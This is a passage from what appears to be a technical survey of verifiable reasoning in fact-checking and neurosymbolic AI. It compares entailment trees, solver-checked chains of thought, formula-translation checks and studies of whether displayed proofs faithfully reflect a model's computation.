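| Separate sentences | 57.7 | 50.0 | 81.7 | 60.6 |
| Separate facts, basic method | 54.9 | 46.6 | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| Separate facts, improved method | 60.7 | 49.1 | 80.8 | 70.7 |

The improved method beat the ordinary classifier on ANLI and WNLI but scored more than four points lower on each of the other two datasets. With a larger classifier, the basic method reduced accuracy on ANLI from 68.1% to 62.2%, and the improvements raised it to 67.7%. So the loss of accuracy can be small on the kind of text used in training, but it may be larger on other kinds of text.

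The rule's main weakness is that it cannot combine facts. Neither of the two Wikipedia sentences about Los Angeles County entails the claim about the Rodney King riots, so if the facts stay separate, the output should be "neutral". The extra fact can merge the relevant information into one sentence, but then the language model makes the inference while writing that fact, and the rule doesn't show it. Stacey and colleagues checked 100 examples and found that in 21% no single fact truly implied the whole statement, compared with 46% without the extra facts.

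### Trees for fact-checking and multi-step questions

More recent systems divide the claim instead of the text. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) uses GPT-4o to split a claim into parts that jointly entail it, and to split those parts again until they are simple. For example, "The hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba, and Haiti" becomes a separate claim for each place. For each part, the program retrieves evidence from documents, images, video or audio. The model makes a rough estimate of how likely the part is to be true, then adjusts it for each piece of evidence.

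To combine two parts $A$ and $B$, the program can use $P(A \cap B) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B)$, asking the model how likely $A$ is if $B$ is true. This avoids Entailer's assumption that the parts are independent. Sanders and Van Durme found that the product penalises answers with many parts. That is correct for estimating the probability that everything in the answer is true, but it is a poor way to compare a detailed answer with a vague one. They therefore average the scores of the parts when comparing answers. However, one false part makes the whole claim false but may barely lower the average.

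Sanders and Van Durme report that Bonsai performed as well as specialised systems that give no derivation. Its estimates for ambiguous photographs were also closer to people's estimates than those from plain prompts or a trained classifier.

In other recent trees, the links are looser than entailment. *ToE* (2026) describes a program that divides a claim into two to four parts, such as its location, its central event and the credibility of its source, and gives each part a weight. Weights make sense for rating a claim's overall credibility, but a claim that asserts several things is false if any one of them is false, whatever its weight. In *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the branches are arguments for and against the claim, and a language model compares them in pairs to determine the verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues report that this method outperformed strong competitors. This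 kind of tree can represent conflicting evidence, which a derivation omits, but the verdict depends on which arguments the model rates as stronger. *Reasoning in Trees* (2026) divides a question into smaller questions and answers them from the bottom up. The resulting tree records the order in which the questions were answered, and it becomes a derivation only if someone restates the answers as propositions and checks that they entail the final one.

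Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the fact-checking performance of language models*, also had a language model judge which evidence supports a claim and which refutes it. The model then wrote a justification for each side, and a trained classifier chose the verdict from the two. On RAW-FC, a dataset of claims rated true, half-true or false, the best version reached a macro-F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier system. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict and averages the results. Language models that chose the verdict from the same kind of justifications without further training scored at most 0.43, and all did worse than when they saw the raw evidence. So most of the improvement depended on the trained classifier, and how it weighs the two sides is unexplained. When a claim had no evidence on one side, the language model wrote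 that side's justification from memory, so some of the reasons a reader sees may have no source.

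## Derivations written by language models and checked by solvers

A language model that judges derivations can accept a fallacy because it is well phrased. A solver can't make this mistake because it only tests whether formulas can be true together. But the sentences must first be translated into formulas, and in most systems a language model does the translation.

### Logical notation without a solver

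Some early fact-checkers used the notation of logic without its proofs. Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, presented FOLK, which works as follows:

1. A language model splits the claim into predicates, all of which must be true for the claim to be true.
2. The model writes a question for each predicate.
3. A Google search supplies the answers.
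4. The model compares each predicate with the answers, combines its judgements into a verdict, and writes an explanation.

One claim is that Lubabalo Kondlo took silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games and that this event was inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011. The search results confirmed the medal but dated the inauguration to December 2011, so FOLK correctly rejected the claim. However, its explanation gives the date as December 2012, and nothing in the program checks the explanation against the evidence. The predicate for the medal, "Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal)", also omits the event, so a silver medal from any competition would satisfy it. The model itself judges whether the predicates are jointly true, and only the search results come from outside it.

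ProgramFC, which Pan and colleagues published in the same year, relies less on the model. Kekatos and colleagues describe it as turning a claim into a program whose steps call functions for smaller tasks. The program combines the functions' results in a fixed way, but running it does not check that the program means the same as the claim or that each function returns the right result.

Wang and Shu compared FOLK with ProgramFC on six kinds of claim, and FOLK had the higher macro-F1 on five. FOLK scored 60.4 to ProgramFC's 52.9 on claims that combine four facts, but 66.3 to ProgramFC's 71.0 on claims that combine two. The samples were small, with 100 claims from each dataset. Three raters also ranked FOLK's explanations of 30 claims as slightly sounder than those from two ordinary prompting methods, but a ranking doesn't show how many explanations were valid.

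### Checking a chain of thought step by step

In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) use a solver to check the reasoning itself. Their program, VeriCoT, starts with no established formulas and handles each step of a chain of thought in turn:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it fails after several attempts, the program labels the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver Z3 checks whether the established formulas contradict the step. If they do, the label is "contradiction".
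3. Z3 checks whether the established formulas entail the step. If they do, the step joins them.
4. If they neither contradict nor entail it, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source documents or common sense. The program translates these, discards any that conflict with the established formulas, and asks Z3 again. If the step now follows, it joins the established formulas along with its new premises. Otherwise the label is "ungrounded".

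A chain passes if every step follows. In Feng and colleagues' main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.

| Step | Premise that the program adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | common sense |
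| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies | document |
| Charlie qualifies | None | |

The formula for the second step is $\text{age}(\text{charlie}, 2023) \le 18$, and its added premise is

$$\forall x, y:\ \text{age}(x, y) \le y - \text{birthYear}(x).$$

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step follows. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15". But the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with "at most 15". Unless another premise sets a lower limit, the correct label is "ungrounded".

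The solver may contribute little, as in the first step, whose premise is the step itself. That step follows trivially, so it only remains to check whether the question contains that information. The model chooses common-sense premises to make a step follow, so they can make an argument valid without improving it, as the conditional did in the bulb fallacy. Feng and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the premises. Depending on the dataset, it found that 87% to 96% of the premises from the text had a basis there. It judged 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, but only 77% to 81% necessary.

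### What the failure labels mean

Feng and colleagues give an example of each label:

- Ungrounded: From "the mouse eats the tiger", a model correctly derived that the mouse visits the rabbit, but it added along the way that no other animal eats anything.
- Contradiction: A model concluded that certain channels in cell membranes let large therapeutic molecules through. The established premises limited the channels to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and put all such therapeutic molecules above that.
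- Untranslatable: In a tax case, a model remarked that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logical language cannot express a mere possibility.

The labels only roughly indicate what went wrong. The text about the mouse also states that the rabbit eats the dog, so the model's addition is false, not just unsupported. VeriCoT missed the contradiction because it collects only the premises that steps need, and no step had needed the one about what the rabbit eats. The remark about jurisdiction was harmless, and the chain passed once the model deleted it.

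The table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Dataset | Correct answers | Correct answers with a passing chain | Passing chains with a correct answer | Share of correct answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (invented rules) | 75.8% | 42.5% | 94.1% | 56% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 26% |
| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 13.2% | 87.0% | 17% |

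On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is correct. On BioASQ, passing chains had correct answers only three percentage points more often than chains overall, and with about 86 passing chains, that difference could be due to chance. A failure is weak evidence of a wrong answer on all three datasets, especially the two with realistic text, where most chains with correct answers failed.

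When the model was given the errors and revised its chains, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. Answer accuracy changed by less than two points. Revision therefore mostly produced better derivations of the same answers, and a revised chain cannot be a record of how the model first reached its answer.

### Checking during generation

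VeriCoT checks a chain only after the model has finished it, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later steps. LogicTrack, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *LogicTrack*, checks each step before the model writes the next. The model has to state the premises a step uses, any background knowledge it assumes, and its conclusion. Another model translates these into formulas, and the step receives the reward

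$$\text{SBR} = \lambda R_{\text{fidelity}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{verify}}.$$

$R_{\text{fidelity}}$ is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable, and together they are consistent; otherwise it is 0. $R_{\text{verify}}$ is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, 0 if the premises refute it or the translation is malformed, and between 0 and 1 if the solver reaches no decision. If the reward for a step or the average reward so far is too low, the model receives a short description of the failure and rewrites the step.

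The partial reward is meant for steps that are too hard for the solver, but ordinary fallacies seem to earn it too. The premises of the bulb fallacy, for example, neither entail nor refute its conclusion. If $\lambda$ and the partial reward were both 0.5, such a step would score 0.75 and pass a threshold of 0.7.

Across eight benchmarks, LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5%. The average share of answers that were correct and had every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. Some of this second gain is automatic, because the program rewrites steps until they pass a check much like the one later used to grade them. The accuracy gain is not automatic, but it varied by benchmark. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9% on ProofWriter and fell from 61.9% to 54.6% on LogiQA, a set of questions in ordinary language.

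### Training on verified steps

Checking every step with a solver is slow, so other researchers use the solver only in training. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding only correct answers. On hard problems from ProverQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, its accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.3%. But the proportion of problems it answered correctly with valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%, so most of its correct answers still lacked a valid derivation.

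They then gave the full reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and a prover accepted every step. A correct answer with an unverified step earned 0.3. Accuracy was about the same, at 93.0%, but 76.1% of the problems now had a correct answer with valid reasoning. Having the model write complete proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, did much worse, at 33.1%. Few of the proofs ran, and those that did were often a single automatic command with little connection to the written reasoning.

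The table shows how much these methods increased the share of correct answers with valid steps. For LogicTrack, I use the published average share of all problems that received a fully verified correct answer.

| Model and method | Correct answers | Correct answers with valid steps | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary chain of thought | 70.7% | 21.5% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogicTrack | 78.5% | 46.6% | 59% |
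| Qwen2.5-7B, reward for answers | 91.3% | 22.0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward for answers and steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 82% |

A solver judged GPT-4o-mini's steps and a language model judged Qwen2.5-7B's, so only rows for the same model are comparable. Chen and colleagues used a language model because the formulas may leave out part of the written reasoning, and a chain can then pass the prover but still contain a fallacy.

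*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF-R1, a method that also controls which conclusions the model may build on. Each step names its premises, its conclusion and the rule of inference it applies. Later steps can cite the conclusion if the solver confirms that it follows, but a step that cites a rejected conclusion fails. The program also traces the derivation back from the answer, and only the steps it reaches share in the reward for a correct answer, so a test of weak relevance serves as a training signal.

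On ProverQA, 94.4% of the steps written by the trained Qwen3-8B model passed both the solver and a check that the named rule justified the step. The best competing method reached 89.3%. These rates are for individual steps, so the rate for whole derivations is usually lower.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the method missing. On the hard problems, removing the solver-based reward lowered the pass rate for steps from 90.2% to 57.7%, but accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 90.3%. Accuracy gave little indication of how many steps were valid, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Telling a model the correct answer doesn't reliably help it find faulty steps either. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct answers when asking them to find faulty steps in other derivations, and this made no significant difference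 in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### A valid proof of a different claim

Both training experiments supplied the premises as formulas, so the models could not mistranslate them. Mistranslation is the main weakness of the approach when the premises are in ordinary text, because a solver checks only the formula it receives.

Suppose a class has two students, Ana and Ben. Ana has read only *Emma*, and Ben has read only *Dracula*. The claim is "There is a book that every student has read", which is false. Its correct translation is

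$$\exists y\,\big(\text{Book}(y) \land \forall x\,(\text{Student}(x) \rightarrow \text{Read}(x, y))\big).$$

A language model might put the quantifiers in the wrong order:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Student}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Book}(y) \land \text{Read}(x, y))\big).$$

This formula means that every student has read some book or other. The solver can derive it:

1. Ana has read a book. (from the evidence)
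2. Ben has read a book. (from the evidence)
3. Ana and Ben are the only students. (from the evidence)
4. Every student has read a book. (from 1, 2 and 3)

The derivation is sound, but line 4 does not state the claim. A system that accepts the translation will output "supported" and attach a proof. Kekatos and colleagues call such a result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it passes scrutiny that a verdict alone would fail. They found no study of how often this happens in fact-checking.

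The best available figures come from logic benchmarks. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three small language models translate sentences from three standard benchmarks, and between 66% and 74% of the formulas matched the reference translation. They then wrote longer sentences with 7 to 10 predicates each. Of 3,000 translations of these, 1,288 were malformed, 692 matched the reference, and 1,020 were well-formed but did not match. Malformed formulas do little harm because a program can detect them, but the well-formed mismatches are dangerous, although some may be legitimate alternative readings or differ only in predicate names.

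Larger models probably do better. In Ansari and Liza's study of human-written derivations, o3-mini mistranslated only 8% of the sampled passing steps. But even at that rate, errors accumulate over a long derivation.

### Checking the translation

One way to catch a mistranslation is to ask a language model whether the formula matches the sentence. Another is a round trip, in which a model translates the formula into English and then into a formula again, and a solver compares the two formulas. A round trip can miss a mistake that the model makes in both directions, and it can reject a correct formula because of a mistake in translating it back.

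Clark and Katz's program, FOL-Proof, compares the formula with translations that don't come from a language model:

1. A parser with a hand-written English grammar finds the possible structures of the sentence.
2. Another program lists the possible orders of the quantifiers and negations in each structure.
3. Fixed rules turn each result into a formula.
4. Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these. If $\varphi$ is the model's formula and $\psi$ is one of the others, they are equivalent when $\neg(\varphi \leftrightarrow \psi)$ cannot be true.

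FOL-Proof certifies the formula if it finds a match and rejects it if a complete search finds none. If it can't complete the search, it abstains. Clark and Katz tested the remedies on 1,000 correct translations of their long sentences and 1,000 translations with one deliberate error each, such as a reversed implication.

| Check | Correct translations accepted | Wrong translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
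| One language model (Qwen) | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority vote of three language models | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Round trip, majority vote | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |

The language models accepted nearly all the correct translations but also at least half of the wrong ones, while the round trip rejected almost everything. FOL-Proof got its perfect score on controlled English, using conversion rules that Clark and Katz had adapted to each benchmark, so the score is unlikely to carry over to newspaper text.

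FOL-Proof also accepts any reading that the grammar allows, including some that speakers rarely intend. For example, it certified formulas that translated "Some A is not B" as "No A is B". Many sentences also have more than one natural reading. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that they read different ones, and Clark and Katz cite an audit that found such ambiguity in up to 48% of sentences. FOL-Proof would certify a formula for either reading, so a fact-checker would still have to find out which one the speaker meant.

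Strict checking also reduces the number of questions answered. When a program answered only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in the problem, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter, 57% on PrOntoQA and 70% on RuleTaker. Without the check, it answered 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions correctly, and 14.8% of its answers were wrong.

Rejected formulas are hard to repair. A language model given three more attempts at each of 500 rejected formulas repaired 4.8% when told only to try again and 22.8% when given a short diagnosis. Showing it formulas that FOL-Proof would accept raised the rate to 62.6%, but most of the translation then came from the grammar rather than the model.

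### Why financial figures are easier

VeriFin, the program that checks answers about company accounts, avoids most of the translation problem because companies have already put the relevant facts into a formal language. US companies tag the figures in their filings in a format called XBRL, which records what each number measures, its period and its unit. A language model interprets the question and proposes a calculation. VeriFin then takes the values from the tags and requires a documented source for the formula. If the calculation gives $\hat{v}$ and the answer under test is $v$, Z3 checks that

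$$|\hat{v} - v| \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is half of the last unit that the filing reports. If a filing gives figures in millions of dollars, an answer can differ from the calculated value by at most half a million.

VeriFin accepted none of the 92 wrong answers in its main comparison, which used 600 questions. Hall and colleagues also found no false acceptances with five other models' answers or on two further datasets. VeriFin also accepted more correct answers than a language model acting as judge. Among one model's answers to the 600 questions, VeriFin accepted 304 correct ones and no wrong ones, while the judge accepted 166 correct ones and 87 wrong ones.

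These results apply only to arithmetic claims about figures that have XBRL tags and are connected by a documented formula. "Apple spends too much on research" is not an arithmetic claim, and most political claims meet none of these three conditions. The 600 questions were also unusually favourable because Hall and colleagues built them from calculations that 28 companies declare in their filings, which are one of the sources VeriFin uses for its formulas. This may be why VeriFin abstained on only 1.2% of the questions.

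Even within these limits, an accepted figure can come from accounts that are wrong. *FinVerify* (2026), which reuses some of the same test answers, warns that an accepted claim is not an audit opinion and sends the claims it flags to a human reviewer.

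## What faithfulness by construction guarantees

Some systems compute their output from the derivation they display. In ProoFVer, a neural network writes a proof in natural logic, and an automaton reads the proof's operators and ends in a verdict. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the proofs are faithful by construction. Written out as a derivation, the argument is:

1. The verdict is a fixed function of the displayed proof. (premise)
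2. Whatever fixes the verdict explains it. (premise)
3. The displayed proof explains the verdict. (from 1 and 2)

Premise 1 is true. The automaton receives only the operators, so anyone with its table can work out the verdict and how a different operator would change it. Krishna and colleagues also asked 15 people who did not know how the automaton works to predict ProoFVer's verdicts, with the operators replaced by plain English phrases. They were right 81.67% of the time with the proofs and 69.44% with only the retrieved evidence. This shows that the proof reveals the verdict, but it doesn't show what led the network to write that proof.

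Premise 2 is false as it stands. The crude fact-checker outputs "supported" whenever most of a claim's words occur in the evidence. We could make it write a one-line proof that pairs the whole claim with the whole evidence, using the equivalence operator if most words match and the independence operator if they don't. The automaton would turn equivalence into "supported" and independence into "not enough information". The proof would determine the verdict but not explain it, because the operator would only restate the verdict and the proof would omit the word count behind it.

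Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that explanations of this kind accurately describe the symbolic part of the computation but do not explain how the network arrived at the symbols. ProoFVer's operators do cause the verdict, so the proof has process faithfulness, but only for the automaton's part of the computation. A reader who sees the alternation operator next to "novel" and "short story" will also assume that the network chose the operator because of those two phrases, which the proof does not show.

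### Steps chosen to fit a verdict

ProoFVer's network could determine the verdict first and then write operators that lead to it. It reads the claim and all five evidence sentences before it writes anything, so it already has the information it needs for a verdict. Its training did nothing to prevent this. The program that constructed the training proofs discarded every sequence of operators that did not end in the known verdict. If a supported claim had one pair of phrases without an operator and all the other pairs were equivalent, the program could fill the gap with equivalence or forward entailment, regardless of what the two phrases meant.

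In QA-NatVer, a verdict on the whole claim openly influences the choice of proof. Among the candidate proofs, which divide the claim into phrases differently, the system selects the one with the highest total of two scores:

$$\text{score} = s_p + s_v.$$

The score $s_p$ is the language model's average confidence in the proof's operators. To compute $s_v$, the system gives the model the whole claim and all the evidence, and measures its confidence in the proof's verdict. Suppose one proof ends in "refuted" with $s_p = 0.8$ and another ends in "supported" with $s_p = 0.7$. If the model's confidence is 0.3 in "refuted" and 0.6 in "supported", the totals $s_p + s_v$ are 1.1 and 1.3. The system then displays the "supported" proof, even though the model is less confident in its operators, and the reader doesn't see the $s_v$ scores that decided the choice.

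Aly and colleagues found that removing the verdict score lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 60.3%. The score must have changed the verdict on at least 3.7% of the claims, and probably on more, since corrections and new mistakes partly cancel out. However, QA-NatVer's questions about an operator contain only the two phrases being compared, so the verdict on the whole claim can affect which division of the claim is chosen but not the operator for a given pair. Displaying $s_v$ next to the proof would let readers see when it had changed the result.

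A defender of ProoFVer can cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues. ProoFVer's accuracy on the development claims fell from 80.23% to 58.29% when the program chose arbitrarily among the operator sequences that fitted the known verdict, instead of using the annotators' records of how they had written each claim. All the training proofs still ended in the correct verdict, so a network that chose the verdict first and then added operators that had no effect on it should have done about as well as before. The operators therefore seem to carry information that the network needs.

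But noisier training targets could also explain the fall. Suppose the network rates "supported" as the most likely verdict but, after training on arbitrary choices between operators, splits its confidence into 0.3 for equivalence, 0.3 for forward entailment and 0.4 for alternation. It will output alternation, which makes the verdict "refuted", even though the two operators that would have led to "supported" have a combined confidence of 0.6. This explanation also fits the results Krishna and colleagues got when they replaced the annotators' records with a classifier's guesses. ProoFVer's accuracy was 64.65% when the classifier was 69.07% accurate, and 78.61% when the classifier was 84.85% accurate. More accurate operators in training produce better verdicts, but this would be true whether the network derives its verdict from the operators or selects operators to fit the verdict it already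 rates most likely.

### Labels smuggled into an explanation

An older kind of explainable system has the same weakness. A selector picks out some words of a text, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers have generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else. But in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe what they call Trojan explanations, in which the selector computes a label from the full text and encodes it in its selection. For example, it can choose words near the beginning for one label and near the end for another. The predictor learns to read this code and can ignore what the words mean. The selector could also choose commas for one label and full stops for another, or signal a label by selecting no informative words.

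Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the selections contained such information by training a separate classifier to predict a system's output from only the positions of the selected words. The classifier beat chance for all three systems, by 0.1 to 19 percentage points. On film reviews, for example, it was right 69.11% of the time for one system, where guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors used the positions. Reviewers may put praise and complaints in different parts of a review, so a selector that works as intended could produce a similar pattern.

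The explanation can mislead even without a code. In another of their examples, a review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system labels it negative and displays the word "disappointed". But the selector has learned that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews. It first computes a negative label from "Iran", and only then passes on "disappointed". If we replace "Iran" with "Hawaii", the label changes to positive. The explanation is faithful in the usual sense because the predictor received only "disappointed", but it omits "Iran", which determined the label.

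In ProoFVer, the network that writes the proof acts as the selector, and the automaton acts as the predictor. The automaton's table is fixed, so the two cannot develop a private code based on commas or positions. But the problem with "Iran" could still occur. A network could learn that claims containing "only" are usually false, compute "refuted" from that word, and then put the alternation operator next to a more plausible pair of phrases. ProoFVer's high accuracy on Symmetric FEVER, which exposes systems that judge a claim by its wording, suggests that it does not often do this, but the network could still reach a verdict in some other way before it writes the proof.

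Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to openly make the prediction first. The predictor classifies the full text, the selector looks for words that support the result, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same label when it sees only those words. This order makes it clear that the selected words did not cause the prediction. A fact-checker could likewise announce its verdict, search for a proof that ends in it, and either present the proof as a justification or report that it found none. This would give up the claim that the proof describes the process, since construction alone never established that claim.

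### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also give a correct rule misleadingly named facts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem in systems where a network recognises concepts in an image and a fixed rule derives a label from them. Such systems usually train on the labels alone, because marking every concept by hand is expensive. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the labels are accurate and follow the rule but the concepts are wrong.

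Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example. A network has to assign the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 to images of those four digits, using each number once. It learns from two constraints: the numbers for the images of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the numbers for the images of 1 and 2. Eight assignments satisfy both constraints, and only one is correct. Suppose the network learns one that swaps 1 and 2. Given an image of a 1 and an image of a 2, it produces this derivation:

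1. The first image shows a 2. (from the network)
2. The second image shows a 1. (from the network)
3. The digits in the two images add up to 3. (from 1 and 2)

The derivation is valid and its conclusion is true, but both premises are false. The mistake shows up only with other inputs, such as two images of a 1, for which the network's total would be 4 instead of 2.

Extra constraints can remove shortcuts. If we require the image of a 1 to be assigned the number 1, only two of the eight assignments remain. (Takemura and colleagues write that four remain, which is true only if different digits may share a number.) With a large set of constraints, it is harder to check whether only the correct assignment remains. Takemura and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, but their program finds the exact answer if given enough time.

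The general reason for shortcuts is simple. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true concepts in an input $x$, $f(x)$ the concepts that the network recognises, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network gets every label right if

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(f^*(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This does not imply that $f = f^*$. If $\beta$ gives the same label to two different sets of concepts, a sufficiently flexible network can confuse them and still predict every label correctly. More data of the same kind does not help. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will always stop correctly, even if the training images include every combination of the two. But its explanation for stopping for a pedestrian will be that the light is red. If engineers reuse the network in an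 ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

A network can satisfy looser constraints without recognising anything. Marra and colleagues describe a task in which the only requirement is that the digits in two images add up to the digit in a third. A network can meet this requirement by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

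Marconato and colleagues find reasoning shortcuts in many published experiments, but consider it hard to estimate how common these shortcuts are in real applications. Label accuracy cannot reveal them, and the networks tend to be very confident in the wrong concepts. One way to detect the problem is to train five to ten networks to give the same labels while using different concepts where possible. Their concepts will match where the task determines them and differ elsewhere. This shows users which concepts to distrust, but doesn't correct them.

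Labelling even a few concepts directly can help a great deal. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) represent each concept by a prototype, the average of the network's internal representations of its labelled examples, and classify new inputs by their distance from the prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, this method raised the concept macro-F1 of DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic rules, from 4% to 96% on a handwritten digit task and from 25% to 94% on a geometric shape task. The method works best when the network's representations of the same concept lie close together, which is less likely for varied photographs than for digits.

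Some newer systems avoid training on labels by having a general vision-language model recognise the concepts. This removes one cause of shortcuts, but correct answers can still rest on wrong concepts. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) presents a system that passes the recognised concepts to an exact implementation of the correct rule. In one experiment, a program randomly reversed some of the correct concepts. The answers became less accurate as the errors increased, but their accuracy never fell below that of the concepts. It could not, because an input with all its concepts right always gets the right answer, and one with a wrong concept sometimes does too.

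The same reasoning applies to natural logic, with operators in place of visual concepts. Equivalence and forward entailment both leave a supported claim supported, so a correct verdict doesn't determine which of them is right for a pair of phrases. ProoFVer does seem to use operators in ways that don't match their meanings, since it sometimes labelled even identical phrases as independent. QA-NatVer, which was trained on a few hand-written proofs, never made this mistake. The systems differ in other ways, but the comparison fits Andolfi and Giunchiglia's finding that a few direct labels can be more useful than many indirect ones.

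### From a faithful account to a belief about the world

Even a completely faithful explanation may give no reason to believe what it appears to reveal about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue this about models that scientists use to study natural phenomena. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither compares the model's workings with those of the phenomenon, so passing both cannot justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

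Their first case is a set of networks that detected a respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers labeling the left and right sides of an image. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanations did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease. To do that, researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

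Testing on more hospitals exposes a misleading feature only if the feature fails to predict the disease at one of them. Oh and Jin suggest that the positioning of patients might predict the diagnosis at every hospital available for testing. A model that relied on positioning would then make the same predictions as one that relied on signs of disease, and no accuracy test could distinguish them. Testing both models on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but researchers would have to create such a case deliberately, which they would do only if they already suspected that positioning is not part of the disease.

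The problem remains even if a model predicts every outcome perfectly. Two such models can compute the same function by different methods, only one of which resembles the natural process that produces the outcomes. Each model can have a perfectly faithful explanation, but only one of those explanations is true of the phenomenon.

One reply is to build the correct causal structure into the model, so that a faithful explanation has to describe it. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but the structure is then the researchers' assumption about the world, and it needs its own evidence. They also accept that a reliable model gives some reason to believe its predictions, and that faithful explanations can suggest hypotheses worth testing.

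Oh and Jin's distinction between describing a model and justifying a belief also applies to fact-checking, which they do not discuss. ProoFVer's proof that "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh rested on a false entailment. Even if the proof perfectly described the network's reasoning, it would give no reason to believe the claim. Conversely, a sound derivation from reliable evidence justifies its conclusion even if the network generated it after producing the verdict. The reader has to check the evidence and the steps in either case.

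## Experiments on whether the stated steps match the computation

A reader can check a derivation's premises and steps without knowing anything about the model, but it takes experiments to find out whether the model computed its output that way. In some, researchers change the question, the written steps or the network's internal states, and compare the result with what the explanation implies. In the simplest, they only ask people to predict the model's output from its explanation.

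### Predicting the verdict from the proof

Krishna and colleagues found that readers predicted ProoFVer's verdicts more accurately from its proofs than from the retrieved evidence. The 15 readers were doctoral students, postdocs and industry researchers. Each of the 60 claims appeared once with its proof and once with all five retrieved sentences, and three readers judged each version.

| ProoFVer's verdict | Predicted from the proof | Predicted from the evidence |
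|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.67% | 73.33% |
| Refuted | 86.67% | 70.00% |
| Not enough information | 66.67% | 65.00% |

The proofs hardly helped readers predict the verdict "not enough information". Readers often filled gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge and then predicted one of the other two verdicts.

Part of the improvement on the other verdicts may come from the wording. The plain English phrase that replaced the negation operator means that the evidence refutes part of the claim, which nearly reveals the verdict. Readers who saw the proofs also had less to read, because they were given only the sentences the proofs used.

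The study is also limited in what it can show about how ProoFVer works, because Krishna and colleagues chose claims on which ProoFVer and two ordinary classifiers, CorefBERT and KGAT, gave the same verdict. The readers would therefore have predicted CorefBERT's verdicts just as accurately from ProoFVer's proofs, although CorefBERT never used them. A good justification of the same verdict might have helped the readers equally well.

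### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation can't simply give away the answer if the observer has to predict the model's response to a different question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models in this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer.
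2. The researchers pick another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
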